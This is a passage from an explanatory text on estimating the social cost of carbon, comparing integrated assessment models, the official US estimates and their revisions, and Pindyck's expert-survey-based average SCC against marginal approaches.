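William Nordhaus developed DICE and first presented it in 1990, Chris Hope developed PAGE in 1991, and Richard Tol began FUND soon afterwards. All three models are simple enough to run thousands of times on an ordinary computer. The table describes them roughly as the working group used them. The SCC figures are for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2007 prices, at a discount rate of 3 percent, and come from the group's 2016 report, *Technical Update of the Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis*.

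| Model | Detail | How warming does damage | Catastrophe | Mean SCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | One world economy | Rises roughly with the square of temperature | Expected loss built into the damage function | $38 |
| PAGE | Eight regions | Power of temperature, with an uncertain exponent | A separate event that may or may not happen | $68 |
| FUND | Sixteen regions, about eight kinds of impact | A different formula for each impact; fast warming does more harm | None | $19 |

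The models also differ in whether damage in one year lowers income in later years. In DICE, a year of damage leaves less money to invest, so later years are poorer too. This effect raised the SCC by about 25 percent in the version the working group used in 2010. In PAGE and FUND, economic growth is an input that climate damage doesn't change.

FUND's figure is low because, in the model, carbon dioxide helps crops grow, mild warming saves on heating, and people become less vulnerable as they get richer. In 2010, at a 5 percent discount rate, these benefits outweighed the damage, and FUND's social cost of carbon was slightly negative in all five of the working group's scenarios.

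The working group gave all three models the same emissions, economic growth and discount rates, and the same assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide in the long run. The spread from $19 to $68 must therefore come from the remaining differences between the models, which are largely in their damage functions. The models also differ in their simplified climate physics, which Calel and Stainforth compare in *On the Physics of Three Integrated Assessment Models*.

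Researchers at Resources for the Future, a think tank, and the University of California, Berkeley, built GIVE, a newer model, so that specialists could replace one module without rebuilding the others. It calculates damage country by country in four categories: farming, energy use, sea-level rise, and deaths from heat and cold. EPA used its damage functions in the 2023 estimate described below, and Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* endorses how EPA used them.

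### Thousands of runs and one mean

Nobody knows exactly how much the world will warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide. The key number is *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The working group gave it a probability distribution with a median of 3°C, a two-thirds chance of lying between 2°C and 4.5°C, and a 5 percent chance of exceeding about 7°C. Each run of a model draws a climate sensitivity at random from that distribution, then calculates the SCC by comparing damages with and without the pulse. PAGE and FUND also draw many other uncertain numbers, such as the exponent in the damage function. This repeated random sampling is called a Monte Carlo method.

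The working group ran each of the three models 10,000 times on each of five scenarios for emissions and growth, which produced 150,000 estimates for each discount rate. It gave every model and scenario equal weight and took the mean, which was $42 per ton for 2020 at the central rate of 3 percent. The United States Energy Association's *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon* argues that results pooled over so many dimensions are hard to interpret, and $42 indeed doesn't describe any particular model or future.

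Official tables label this number "average", which is confusing here because it is still a marginal figure. It is the mean of 150,000 estimates of the damage from one more ton.

Taking the mean gives rare, terrible outcomes a weight equal to their probability. How much difference this makes depends on the model. These are the working group's results for one of the five scenarios, called IMAGE, in the same units as before:

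| Model | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $21 | $43 | $48 | $90 | $102 |
| PAGE | $7 | $36 | $87 | $369 | $696 |
| FUND | −$4 | $18 | $23 | $65 | $99 |

PAGE has a lower median than DICE but a much higher mean. The top 5 percent of its runs contribute at least $22 of the $87, and without them the mean would be $69 at most. DICE has almost no tail, partly because the working group varied only its climate sensitivity and kept the rest of the model fixed. Across all five scenarios, PAGE accounts for more than half of the $42. The official figure would have been about $28 if the working group had left PAGE out, so the choice of models greatly affected how much catastrophic damage the SCC included.

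According to the working group's 2016 report, its distributions use all 150,000 results. Only a chart leaves some out, because between 0.2 and 3.7 percent of the estimates were too high to fit on the axis. That chart may be why *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, mistakenly describes the working group as discarding the extreme values before averaging.

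Discarding them would have mattered, particularly if a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Suppose the toy world now faces such a catastrophe. Each degree of warming beyond 2.25°C raises the chance that it has struck by 20 percentage points, and once it strikes, the world permanently loses 15 percent of its output. The pulse raises that chance by 0.01 percentage points in each of the last two periods. In 10,000 runs, the pulse would therefore bring the catastrophe forward into the third period about once, at a cost of $102,000 per ton, and cause it in the fourth period about once, at $59,000 per ton. Every other run would still give $23.50. The mean would be about $40, but an analyst who dropped the two highest results as outliers would get $23.50.

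Even without trimming, a mean like this is unreliable, because a set of 10,000 runs may by chance include two such disasters, five or none. About one set in seven would include none. A modeller can avoid the problem by calculating the change in probability directly and multiplying it by the loss, which is the p′(a)L of the previous section. PAGE worked more like this until its 2009 version, which switched to drawing the event at random.

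Modelers also limit the possible damage before any run begins. The working group ruled out a climate sensitivity above 10°C and stopped all three models in the year 2300. PAGE's 2009 version does not let damage exceed total output. Each limit is easy to defend, but if losses have a fat tail, the limits help determine the mean loss.

The working group also left risk aversion out of its calculation. To partly compensate, it published a fourth figure alongside its three means, the 95th percentile at a 3 percent discount rate, which was $123 for 2020. This figure shows that the SCC could be high, but it would be the same whether the worst 5 percent of outcomes were slightly worse than $123 or a hundred times worse.

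### From $26 to $190

The official US figure for a ton emitted in 2020 has changed several times:

| Period | Central figure | Main discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 (2007 prices) | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2016 | $42 (2007 prices) | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2017–2020 | $1 to $7 | 3% to 7% | United States only |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2023 (EPA) | $190 (2020 prices) | 2% | Worldwide |

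The increase from $26 to $42 came from newer versions of DICE, PAGE and FUND. The sharp drop after 2017 came from policy changes, not climate science. President Trump disbanded the working group in March 2017, and agencies began to leave out damage abroad and use higher discount rates. The working group had estimated in 2010 that between 7 and 23 percent of the damage would fall on the United States, so counting only domestic damage would by itself reduce $42 to between $3 and $10. The Biden administration brought the group back, and its $51 was the old $42 adjusted for inflation, as Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) explains.

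EPA's figure came from a new calculation. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) divides the work into four modules:

- Population, growth and emissions come from a set of probabilistic projections out to 2300, which replace the five fixed scenarios.
- A climate model called FaIR turns emissions into temperature.
- Three damage functions turn temperature into dollars. One works at the level of regions within countries, one is GIVE's, and one summarises earlier published estimates. EPA averaged the results of the three.
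- The discount rate starts at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 percent and declines over time, because nobody knows what interest rates will be in the distant future.

Unlike the working group, EPA also included risk aversion. Its central estimate of $190 uses the 2 percent starting rate. Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the other two figures for 2020 as $120 at 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent. The lower discount rate explains only part of the increase since 2016. The working group's figure at 2.5 percent was $62, or about $75 after adjusting for inflation, so EPA's $120 is about 60 percent higher at a similar rate. In slides for Vermont's climate council, EPA (2024) noted that its estimates still omit many kinds of damage, which amounts to valuing them at zero. EPA thought the estimates were probably too low as a result.

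Academic estimates vary even more. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and surveyed the studies' authors about how a good model should work. The published estimates for 2020 have a heavy right tail, and their mean is $132 with the extremes cut off. Moore and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model on the estimates to learn how each modelling choice affects the SCC, and used it to predict the estimates that studies would produce if they made the choices the surveyed experts thought best.

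The resulting distribution has a median of $185 and a mean of $284, with 90 percent of it between $32 and $874. (The mean is $283 in the journal version by Moore and colleagues.) The mean is about 50 percent higher than the median because the distribution has a long right tail. The range shows how much the answer depends on reasonable modelling choices, but it leaves out any kind of damage that none of the combined studies modelled. The result also depends heavily on the experts' preferences about model structure. The synthesis supports EPA's figure of $190 if one uses the median, but suggests it is a third too low if one uses the mean.

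Federal agencies have now largely stopped using any of these figures. On January 20, 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates in an executive order, *Unleashing American Energy*. He also told EPA to consider removing the SCC from permits and regulation. In May 2025, OMB told agencies to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly requires it. Similarly, EPA decided in January 2026 to stop valuing the health benefits of cleaner air, as described in the previous section.

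### What the damage functions leave out

The damage function is the weakest part of the calculation. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018), MIT economist Robert Pindyck argues that these functions have little basis in theory or data. At ordinary discount rates, he argues, the most likely climate scenarios cause too little damage in present-value terms to matter much. The SCC then depends mainly on the chance of a catastrophe, such as a loss of 20 percent or more of world output, and the models provide very little information about that chance. Pindyck would rather ask experts about catastrophic outcomes directly.

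People who want less climate regulation make a similar complaint. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, calls the damage functions arbitrary. But if they are arbitrary, the true SCC could be much higher or much lower than the official one.

Modellers fit a damage function to studies of moderate warming and then extend the curve. Nordhaus fitted the one in DICE at 2.5°C. In the toy world, warming of 2.5°C costs 1.9 percent of output, and extending the formula to 6°C gives a loss of 10.8 percent. Adding a second term that rises with the seventh power of temperature would increase the loss by only 0.1 percent of output at 2.5°C, but would bring it to 57 percent at 6°C. No study of moderate warming could detect so small a difference at 2.5°C, so these studies can't show which estimate for 6°C is right.

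Two of the three models included some risk of catastrophe, the working group explained in 2010. DICE's damage function included a 4 percent chance of catastrophe at 2.5°C of warming, based on a survey of experts. In PAGE, the chance at that temperature was close to zero. The working group compared these numbers with a survey of climate scientists by Kriegler and colleagues, which put the chance of crossing at least one major *tipping point* at 16 to 36 percent or more if the world warms by about 2 to 4°C. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a different state, as when an ice sheet begins to collapse irreversibly.

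The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because crossing a tipping point need not cause an economic catastrophe, or at least not soon. The experts thought the Greenland ice sheet would take at least 300 years to collapse. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a dollar of damage 300 years from now has a present value of about a hundredth of a cent.

Hope strengthened the catastrophe in PAGE's 2009 version. It becomes possible once warming passes a threshold between 2°C and 4°C, and each further degree adds 10 to 30 percentage points to its probability. If it happens, the European Union permanently loses another 5 to 25 percent of its output, and other regions lose more or less depending on their vulnerability. The toy catastrophe, which raised the SCC from $23.50 to about $40, follows roughly the same pattern.

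Other economists have built tipping points into IAMs in more detail, and the effect on the SCC ranges from modest to enormous:

- Lemoine and Traeger, in *Economics of Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2016), put three tipping points at unknown temperatures into a model descended from DICE. Crossing one can make the others more likely. The optimal carbon tax today, which equals the SCC along the best possible path of emissions, nearly doubles.
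- Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of Multiple Interacting Tipping Points Should Encourage Rapid CO2 Emission Reduction* (2016), used five interacting tipping points, with probabilities based on an existing survey of experts. Their SCC rises nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116.
- Dietz, Rising and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts of Tipping Points in the Climate System* (2021), combined published studies of eight tipping points in a single model. The SCC rises by about 25 percent in their main estimate, with roughly a one in ten chance that it more than doubles.

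Tipping points account for only part of the eightfold increase. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek also changed the attitude to risk of the model's decision-maker, and a risk-averse decision-maker will pay much more to avoid the same danger. Dietz, Rising and colleagues kept closer to the ordinary method and considered most of their estimates too low because many effects of tipping points are still unquantified.

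These studies show that an IAM can include a catastrophe and still produce a marginal figure, so the pulse method is not limited to smooth, gradual damage. They answer Pindyck's objection less well, because the probabilities and the size of the loss still come from expert judgement, with or without a model. The same was true of his own attempt in 2009, when he used a simplified IAM to estimate how much extra a society should pay to avoid extreme outcomes. He mostly found a modest amount, while other economists using different assumptions found very large ones. Weitzman, whose theorem is covered in a later section, showed that under some assumptions the amount has no limit.

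*Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* describes the same difficulty from a modeller's perspective. Dowlatabadi and Morgan, who co-wrote the article, had spent about a decade developing their own IAM, designed to treat uncertainty carefully. Once they allowed for uncertainty in the model's structure as well as its numbers, they could get almost any result, and they stopped developing it. They still think IAMs can give useful qualitative insights.

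### Multiplying by a very large number of tons

An SCC measures the slope of the damage curve at one place, the baseline. For a small policy this is enough. A fuel-economy rule that prevents 50 million tons would cool the toy world by 0.000025°C, and multiplying 50 million tons by $23.50 gives a benefit of $1.2 billion, which is almost exactly what two full runs of the model would give. (If the reductions come in different years, the analyst uses each year's own SCC and discounts the results at the rate used to calculate it.)

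The working group intended its figures only for rules with a small effect on the world's cumulative emissions. It said larger policies raised a separate question, which it did not try to answer.

Suppose that everyone in the toy world acts together and keeps two trillion tons out of the air, which makes every period 1°C cooler. (Real reductions would take decades, but the simplification doesn't affect the point.) Multiplying two trillion tons by the starting SCC of $23.50 gives a benefit of $47 trillion, but running the model with and without the policy gives $35 trillion. The multiplication overstates the benefit by a third because each degree of warming does more damage than the one before, so the last tons prevented would have done less damage than the first. By the end of the programme, the SCC has fallen to $11.50. The average benefit is $17.50 per ton, which here is halfway between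 the marginal benefits at the start and the end.

A threshold can instead make the shortcut underestimate the benefit. Suppose scientists knew that the world would permanently lose 10 percent of its output as soon as warming passed 2.75°C. The baseline passes 2.75°C in the last period with or without the pulse, so the SCC is still $23.50. But the large programme keeps warming below the threshold, which is worth another $39 trillion. The total benefit is then $74 trillion, compared with the shortcut's $47 trillion.

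Both mistakes come from the multiplication. An analyst with an IAM can avoid them by running it once on the baseline and once with the whole programme, then comparing the totals. The $35 trillion and $74 trillion above were calculated this way, and the method works for a programme of any size. But a large programme takes the model through a much wider range of temperatures than a pulse does, so the answer depends on the shape of the damage function over that range, including any thresholds the modeller didn't know about.

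The baseline also matters when a government sets a carbon tax. Pindyck points out that the marginal SCC gives the right tax for today only if current and future emissions follow the optimal path. In the toy world, a government that calculated the SCC on the uncontrolled baseline would set a tax of $23.50. If every country did the same and emissions fell a long way, the damage from one more ton would drop below $23.50, and the tax would be too high. The government could recalculate the SCC on the lower path and adjust the tax, repeating this until the tax equals the SCC. None of the working group's five scenarios was an optimal path. Four assumed business as usual, and the fifth assumed that the world would stabilise greenhouse gases at a level the working group had not chosen by weighing costs and benefits.

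## The case for an average figure when extreme outcomes dominate

In the toy world with a threshold, preventing two trillion tons was worth $74 trillion, an average of $37 per ton. Pindyck proposes an average social cost of carbon of this kind, dividing the benefit of a programme large enough to prevent a climate catastrophe by the emissions the programme prevents. He gets his inputs from a survey of experts instead of an integrated assessment model.

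### How Pindyck calculates the average

An extreme outcome, for Pindyck, is a climate-caused loss of 20 percent or more of world GDP. His programme cuts emissions far enough to make such losses nearly impossible, but smaller losses can still happen. The average SCC is

S = B₀ / ΔE

where B₀ is the present value of the damage avoided and ΔE is the amount of emissions prevented.

To find B₀, he assumes that the share of GDP lost to climate change starts at zero and rises towards a maximum:

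zₜ = z_max × (1 − e^(−βt))

Estimates of the loss at two dates determine β. If the loss in 150 years is about twice the loss in 50 years, β is about 0.01 and the maximum is about 2.5 times the 50-year loss. Let Y be today's world GDP, g its growth rate and R the discount rate. Let D₀ be the expected loss in 50 years under business as usual, as a share of GDP, and D₁ the expected loss once the programme has ruled out the extreme outcomes. Adding up the discounted savings over all future years gives

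B₀ = βY(D₀ − D₁) / [(R − g)(R + β − g)(1 − e^(−50β))]

For ΔE, suppose the world now emits E tons a year. Emissions grow at a yearly rate m₀ under business as usual and at a lower rate m₁, usually negative, under the programme. The difference, discounted and added up over all future years, is

ΔE = (m₀ − m₁)E / [(R − m₀)(R − m₁)]

Pindyck (2016), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, an earlier draft, discounts tons because a simple count would need an arbitrary end date and because postponing a cut makes it cheaper in present-value terms. He assumes that the cost of preventing a ton stays constant after inflation, since technical progress lowers it, deeper cuts raise it, and nobody knows which effect will be larger. Under this assumption, discounting the tons has the same effect as discounting the money spent on preventing them.

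Dividing B₀ by ΔE gives

S = [βY(D₀ − D₁) / (1 − e^(−50β))] / [(m₀ − m₁)E] × [(R − m₀)(R − m₁)] / [(R − g)(R + β − g)]

The first part is roughly the damage avoided a year from now divided by the tons prevented in that year. The second part adjusts this ratio for the growth and discounting of both quantities.

S is a *levelised price*. If someone paid S dollars for every ton the programme prevented, no matter when, the payments would have the same present value as the benefits. The programme as a whole is therefore worthwhile if preventing a ton costs less than S.

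### A worked example

Pindyck illustrates the method with the beliefs of an imaginary expert. The last column removes the two extreme outcomes and scales up the other probabilities so that they still add up to 100 percent.

| Loss of GDP in 50 years | Probability under business as usual | Probability with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 27.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 54.9% |
| 5% | 10% | 11.0% |
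| 10% | 6% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 5% | 0 |
| 50% | 4% | 0 |
| Expected loss | 5.1% | 2.3% |

He rounds the expected losses to 5 and 2.2 percent, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. World GDP is $75 trillion and grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent and β is 0.01. The formula for B₀ then gives

B₀ = 42.36 × $75 trillion × 0.028 = $89 trillion

The world emits 33 billion tons a year. Emissions would grow by 2 percent a year under business as usual, and the programme makes them fall by 2 percent a year instead, so

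ΔE = (0.04 × 33 billion) / (0.02 × 0.06) = 1.10 trillion tons

and the average SCC is $81 per ton.

The two extreme outcomes have a combined probability of 9 percent but account for about 56 percent of the expected damage. To show how much they matter, Pindyck also considers a stricter programme that removes all climate damage, which he assumes would require emissions to fall by 5 percent a year. Its average benefit is $124 per ton, but would be $55 per ton if the extreme outcomes were impossible.

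Catastrophe matters a great deal in this example, but $55 is not negligible. It is higher than the official US figure at the time, which was about $40, even though the government used a lower discount rate that should have raised its figure. So the example doesn't support Pindyck's broader claim that moderate climate damage hardly matters at ordinary discount rates.

### The survey

To find real experts, Pindyck searched for publications on climate change from the previous ten years and took the authors of the most-cited tenth in each of five research areas. He emailed 6,833 of them in the spring of 2016. The questionnaire took about ten minutes and asked, in essence:

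1. How fast will emissions grow over the next 50 years if nobody takes further steps to reduce them?
2. In that case, how much lower will climate change most likely make world GDP in 2066?
3. What is the probability that the loss in 2066 will be at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent?
4. What is the most likely loss in 2150?
5. How fast would emissions have to grow or fall to bring the chance of a loss of 20 percent or more in 2066 close to zero?
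6. What discount rate should governments use?
7. Is your expertise mainly in climate science, economics or both?

Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 5. About 1,000 people replied, but roughly 400 skipped necessary questions or gave answers that made no sense. About 9 percent of the people he contacted gave usable replies. After dropping outliers, he had 534 responses.

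He turned the answers into SCCs in two ways. For the individual estimates, he fitted a probability curve to each person's answers to the third question, calculated that person's SCC at a 3 percent discount rate, and averaged the results. For the group estimates, he fitted one curve to everyone's probabilities and used the group's average answers for the rest, including the discount rate. He tried several curves. In the table, the thin-tailed curve is a gamma distribution and the fat-tailed curve is a Fréchet distribution.

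| Respondents | Mean of individual SCCs | Group SCC, thin-tailed | Group SCC, fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $291 | $209 | $295 |
| Economists | $174 | $149 | $348 |
| Climate scientists | $316 | $200 | $270 |
| North America | $285 | $207 | $278 |
| Europe | $284 | $341 | $482 |
| Developing countries | $374 | $107 | $182 |
| Confident (3 or higher) | – | $108 | $138 |
| Confident, more outliers removed | – | $67 | $86 |

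These figures are high because many respondents thought a catastrophe was quite likely. The curves for the whole sample imply a 26 percent chance that climate change will cost at least a fifth of world GDP in 2066, compared with 9 percent for the imaginary expert.

Respondents also disagreed widely, with about a third of the individual SCCs below $100 and a few above $1,000. Since Pindyck used the same discount rate for every individual estimate, most of this spread must come from respondents' views of the damage. They agreed much more on the remedy, and most thought emissions would have to fall by about 2 percent a year to prevent an extreme outcome.

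The thin-tailed and fat-tailed curves fit the answers about equally well, so the survey can't show which is right. The choice matters most for economists, whose group SCC is lower than climate scientists' with one curve and higher with the other.

Pindyck declines to name a single best figure. He suggests about $80 for readers who trust economists and confident respondents more and want to remove outliers, and about $200 for readers who want to count everyone equally. Both are well above the government's $40. ("Confident" is a generous label, since it includes everyone who chose the midpoint of the scale.)

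### Possible biases

Pindyck acknowledges that the survey falls short of a proper expert elicitation, in which an interviewer makes sure that the experts understand the questions and challenges inconsistent answers. He lacked the resources for this, and he could not go back to respondents because he had promised not to collect identifying information.

Some of the problems he lists probably make the SCC too high. A probability can't be less than zero, so someone guessing at a small one has more room to err upwards. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and may have exaggerated to influence policy. Some respondents may not have known which climate policies were already in force, so may have imagined a worse business-as-usual future than he intended.

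Other errors probably make the estimate of the social cost of carbon (SCC) too low. He asked respondents to include harm to health and ecosystems in the loss of GDP, but some may have overlooked this. Errors in the discount rate also tend to make it too high, which lowers the SCC.

The fifth question is difficult for different reasons. Perhaps no cut in emissions could rule out a 20 percent loss, and respondents may have disagreed about what "near zero" means. He chose 20 percent partly because, in early tests, some people thought a 10 percent loss was unavoidable and others found 50 percent too speculative. He can't tell whether the biases cancel out.

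The questionnaire may also have influenced some answers. Respondents read in it that emissions growth might slow to about 2 percent without further policy, and their average estimate was 2.3 percent.

### One ton and one price

In the 2016 abstract of his paper, Pindyck called the average "a more useful guide for policy" than the marginal SCC. In the 2019 journal version, he claimed only that the average "can be a useful guide". Two of his reasons for using the average don't depend on the discount rate.

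One argument for an average figure is that experts can at least form an opinion about a cut in emissions large enough to prevent a catastrophe. No expert can say what will happen if the world emits one ton less this year. Estimating that requires a model, so an analyst who distrusts the models can't calculate a marginal social cost of carbon.

This is a good reason to ask about large changes, but it doesn't require an average over the whole programme. Pindyck's survey covers only one target, but an analyst could ask respondents for the probability of a 20 percent loss if emissions stay flat, if they fall by 1 percent a year and if they fall by 2 percent a year. The analyst could then calculate the incremental ratio for each step, as health economists do for screening programmes, and no one would have to consider a single ton.

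The other reason is that governments need a figure that stays the same for a long time. The marginal SCC normally rises from year to year, and Pindyck finds it hard to imagine a carbon tax doing the same. In slides for a talk, *Taxes, Targets, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Pindyck (2016) adds that countries could agree more easily on one worldwide tax than on separate national emissions targets. He also considers the usual goal of limiting warming to 2°C arbitrary.

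A constant price is easier to negotiate, but a government can also publish a rising tax schedule years in advance, and the official US estimates already came as a table with a figure for each year of emission. A constant tax also can't guarantee the programme of emissions cuts that justified it. With a tax of $81 per ton, firms will make the cuts that cost them less than the tax. Whether emissions then fall by 2 percent a year depends on how many such cuts are available, which the average SCC doesn't measure.

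Pindyck acknowledges in his 2016 draft that the marginal figure has an advantage. A government that sets the tax equal to the marginal SCC doesn't have to decide in advance how much to cut emissions, because firms will cut by the right amount if the tax is right. Someone calculating an average has to choose the programme of cuts first.

### Why the average is less sensitive to the discount rate

The marginal SCC depends heavily on the discount rate. Moore and colleagues found that discounting accounts for about a quarter of the explained variation in published estimates, more than any other factor. In the toy world, raising the rate from 3 to 5 percent reduces the marginal SCC by about 60 percent. In Pindyck's example, the same change reduces the average SCC by 30 percent, from $101 to $71.

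The first four columns below are from Pindyck's paper. The last column is a new calculation, made by putting his survey's average answers into his formula with the thin-tailed curve.

| Discount rate | Benefit (B₀) | Discounted tons (ΔE) | Average SCC in the example | Average SCC with the survey's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $712 trillion | 5.87 trillion | $121 | $152 |
| 3% | $267 trillion | 2.64 trillion | $101 | $209 |
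| 4% | $89 trillion | 1.10 trillion | $81 | $176 |
| 6% | $26.7 trillion | 0.41 trillion | $65 | $138 |

In the example, the benefit falls about 27-fold between the top and bottom rows, but the average falls only from $121 to $65 because the discounted tons also fall, by about 14-fold. The average is in effect a weighted mean of each year's avoided damage divided by that year's prevented tons. This ratio starts at about $40 per ton and rises towards $162 in the distant future. A different discount rate changes the weight on distant years, but it can't take the average outside that range.

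A steadier SCC doesn't make the decision any less dependent on the discount rate, so the government still has to decide which rate is right. Suppose preventing a ton costs $90. The programme in the example then has a net benefit of $29 trillion at a 3 percent rate and a net loss of $10 trillion at 4 percent.

The example also behaves unusually well because GDP and business-as-usual emissions both grow by 2 percent a year, so the terms R − g and R − m₀ in the formula are equal and cancel out. The survey's respondents expected emissions to grow by 2.34 percent, slightly faster than GDP. The terms then don't cancel, and lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2.5 percent makes the average SCC fall from $209 to $152, as the last column shows. At a discount rate of 2.4 percent, the average SCC is only about $80. The benefit still rises when the discount rate falls, as it should, but the discounted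 tons rise faster. At 2.34 percent or below, the discounted tons are infinite and the formula stops working.

This problem seems to explain why the confident respondents have such a low SCC. Pindyck attributes it mainly to their lower probabilities of extreme outcomes, but the averages he reports suggest otherwise. With the thin-tailed curve, they imply the following:

| | All respondents | Confident respondents |
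|---|---|---|
| Average discount rate | 2.93% | 2.61% |
| Expected growth of emissions | 2.34% | 2.46% |
| Discounted tons | 4.9 trillion | 21 trillion |
| Benefit | $1,020 trillion | $2,290 trillion |
| Average SCC | $209 | $108 |

The confident group's answers imply more than twice the benefit. Its SCC is lower only because its discount rate is so close to its expected emissions growth rate that the discounted tons more than quadruple. European respondents chose almost the same discount rate, 2.60 percent, but expected emissions to grow by 2.14 percent, and their SCC is $341.

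If the confident group had the whole sample's discount rate and emissions growth but kept its other answers, its SCC would be about $230 instead of $108. With more outliers removed, the same change would raise the group's SCC from $67 to about $200. Pindyck's rounding makes both results uncertain by roughly a tenth. The survey therefore gives little reason to believe that confidence goes with a lower SCC, which weakens the case for $80. The individual estimates avoid this problem because Pindyck used the same discount rate and business-as-usual emissions growth for everyone.

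### How far to cut

Even an accurate average can't show how strict a limit should be. Pindyck gives an average for removing only the extreme outcomes and another for removing all damage, and his 2016 draft gives the totals behind the second one. Subtracting one programme from the other gives an incremental ratio that he doesn't calculate:

| Programme | Benefit | Discounted tons | Benefit per ton |
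|---|---|---|---|
| Remove extreme outcomes | $89 trillion | 1.10 trillion | $81 |
| Remove all damage | $159 trillion | 1.28 trillion | $124 |
| Step from the first to the second | $70 trillion | 0.18 trillion | about $380 |

Both averages are far below the $380 per ton that the extra cuts are worth. Suppose preventing a ton always costs $100. Removing only the extreme outcomes would lose $21 trillion, because preventing each ton brings only $81 in benefits. Removing all damage would gain about $31 trillion. A government that considered only the $81 average would do nothing and miss this gain.

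Removing only the extreme outcomes is never best if the cost per ton is constant, as Pindyck assumes. If a ton costs less than $124, removing all damage is better, and if it costs more, neither programme is worthwhile. Stopping after the extreme outcomes makes sense only if the last 0.18 trillion tons are much more expensive to prevent than the rest. They may well be, because cutting emissions by 5 percent a year is much harder than cutting them by 2 percent. But to decide whether to stop there, the government would have to apply the marginal rule and compare the cost of those last tons with $380.

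The $380 figure assumes that a 5 percent yearly fall in emissions would remove all damage. Pindyck doubts this and thinks probably nothing would, since the world would go on warming for a while even without emissions. If removing all damage took an immediate end to all emissions, which would prevent 1.65 trillion discounted tons, the benefit would be about $127 per ton, still well above $81.

The average can also hide steps that are worth very little. Suppose that keeping emissions flat secured 90 percent of the $89 trillion. Those cuts would total 0.83 trillion discounted tons and be worth $97 per ton. The further cuts needed to make emissions fall by 2 percent a year would be worth only $32 per ton. If a ton costs $60 to prevent, the government should keep emissions flat and not cut further, even though the average for the whole programme would still be $81.

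The average works well for choosing between this programme and nothing, because the government can compare $81 with the average cost of preventing a ton. When the damage depends on a threshold, the average can be more useful than a marginal figure, as in the toy world.

### Asking for a price directly

At the end of his paper, Pindyck suggests a simpler survey that asks experts for their own estimate of the SCC. Drupp, Nesje and Schmidt describe a later survey close to this in the online appendix to *Pricing Carbon*. They asked 2,106 people who had published articles on carbon pricing what price they would recommend, and 445 gave a worldwide price for 2020. The mean was $50 per ton for 2020 and $92 for 2030, after the researchers had limited the most extreme answers.

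These experts were about as worried about catastrophe as Pindyck's. About 58 percent of those who answered the question thought there was at least a 20 percent chance that climate change would cost 20 percent or more of GDP in 2070. Pindyck's formula gives an SCC of $200 or more for such beliefs, but the experts recommended a much lower price.

The experts may have been thinking about what voters would accept. Drupp and colleagues deliberately left them free to consider politics, although the question about a worldwide price assumed a world government. Many experts may also not believe that a high chance of catastrophe implies such a high price. Either way, the social cost of carbon that an analyst derives from experts' answers can differ a lot from the price those experts would choose.

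### Keeping the models and changing the inputs

Economists can also use expert opinion without giving up the marginal SCC. Howard and Sylvan (2016), in *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd*, respond to an earlier version of Pindyck's proposal. They agree with him that the official IAMs depend too much on the opinions of the four economists who built them. But they think the models are still worth keeping, because people can't work out the effect of one more ton in their heads. They propose asking many experts about the most uncertain inputs and putting the answers into an existing model.

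A survey was sent to 1,103 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals, and 365 completed it. Asked about 3°C of warming by 2090, respondents expected a mean loss of 10.2 percent of GDP and a median loss of 5.5 percent. Their mean estimate of the chance of losing 25 percent or more was 22 percent, and the median was 10 percent. The mean discount rate they recommended was about 3 percent, and the median was 2 percent.

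Howard and Sylvan then replaced the damage function in a 2013 version of DICE with one that gives a 10.2 percent loss at 3°C. The SCC for 2015 rose from $23 to $113. Allowing for catastrophic losses raised it to $197 in one of their main versions. Without catastrophic losses, the new damage function and the lower discount rates that respondents preferred together raised the SCC about tenfold. This marginal SCC is in the same range as Pindyck's averages for his whole sample, so most of the gap between his figures and the government's may come from the experts' pessimism rather than from averaging.

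This approach fixes the stopping problem, because an analyst can run the recalibrated model for any programme and compare each one with the next. But it still relies on guesswork about extreme warming. Howard and Sylvan asked about damage only at 3°C, so damage at other temperatures is calculated from a formula that assumes it rises with the square of temperature. Their respondents also had trouble with probabilities. About a quarter gave contradictory answers, such as naming a 30 percent loss as the most likely outcome but putting the chance of a loss above 25 percent at only 10 percent. Pindyck's respondents had to estimate five such probabilities and probably found it no easier.

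Official practice has moved towards better model inputs rather than an average SCC, and EPA's 2023 figure of $190 is still marginal. According to an appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Resources for the Future recruited ten experts on economic growth and ten on emissions for its long-term projections, and scored their judgement before combining their answers.

Neither approach works well when the tail is very fat. Pindyck had to cut his curves off at a loss of 99 percent of GDP. Howard and Sylvan fitted fat-tailed distributions to their respondents' answers, but losses above 80 or 90 percent of GDP came up so often that DICE gave absurd results or no solution. They left those distributions out of their estimates. They suggest that if such losses are that likely, it may make more sense to set a limit such as 2°C and look for the cheapest way to meet it than to weigh costs against benefits.

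## The case for limiting total risk before counting cost per unit

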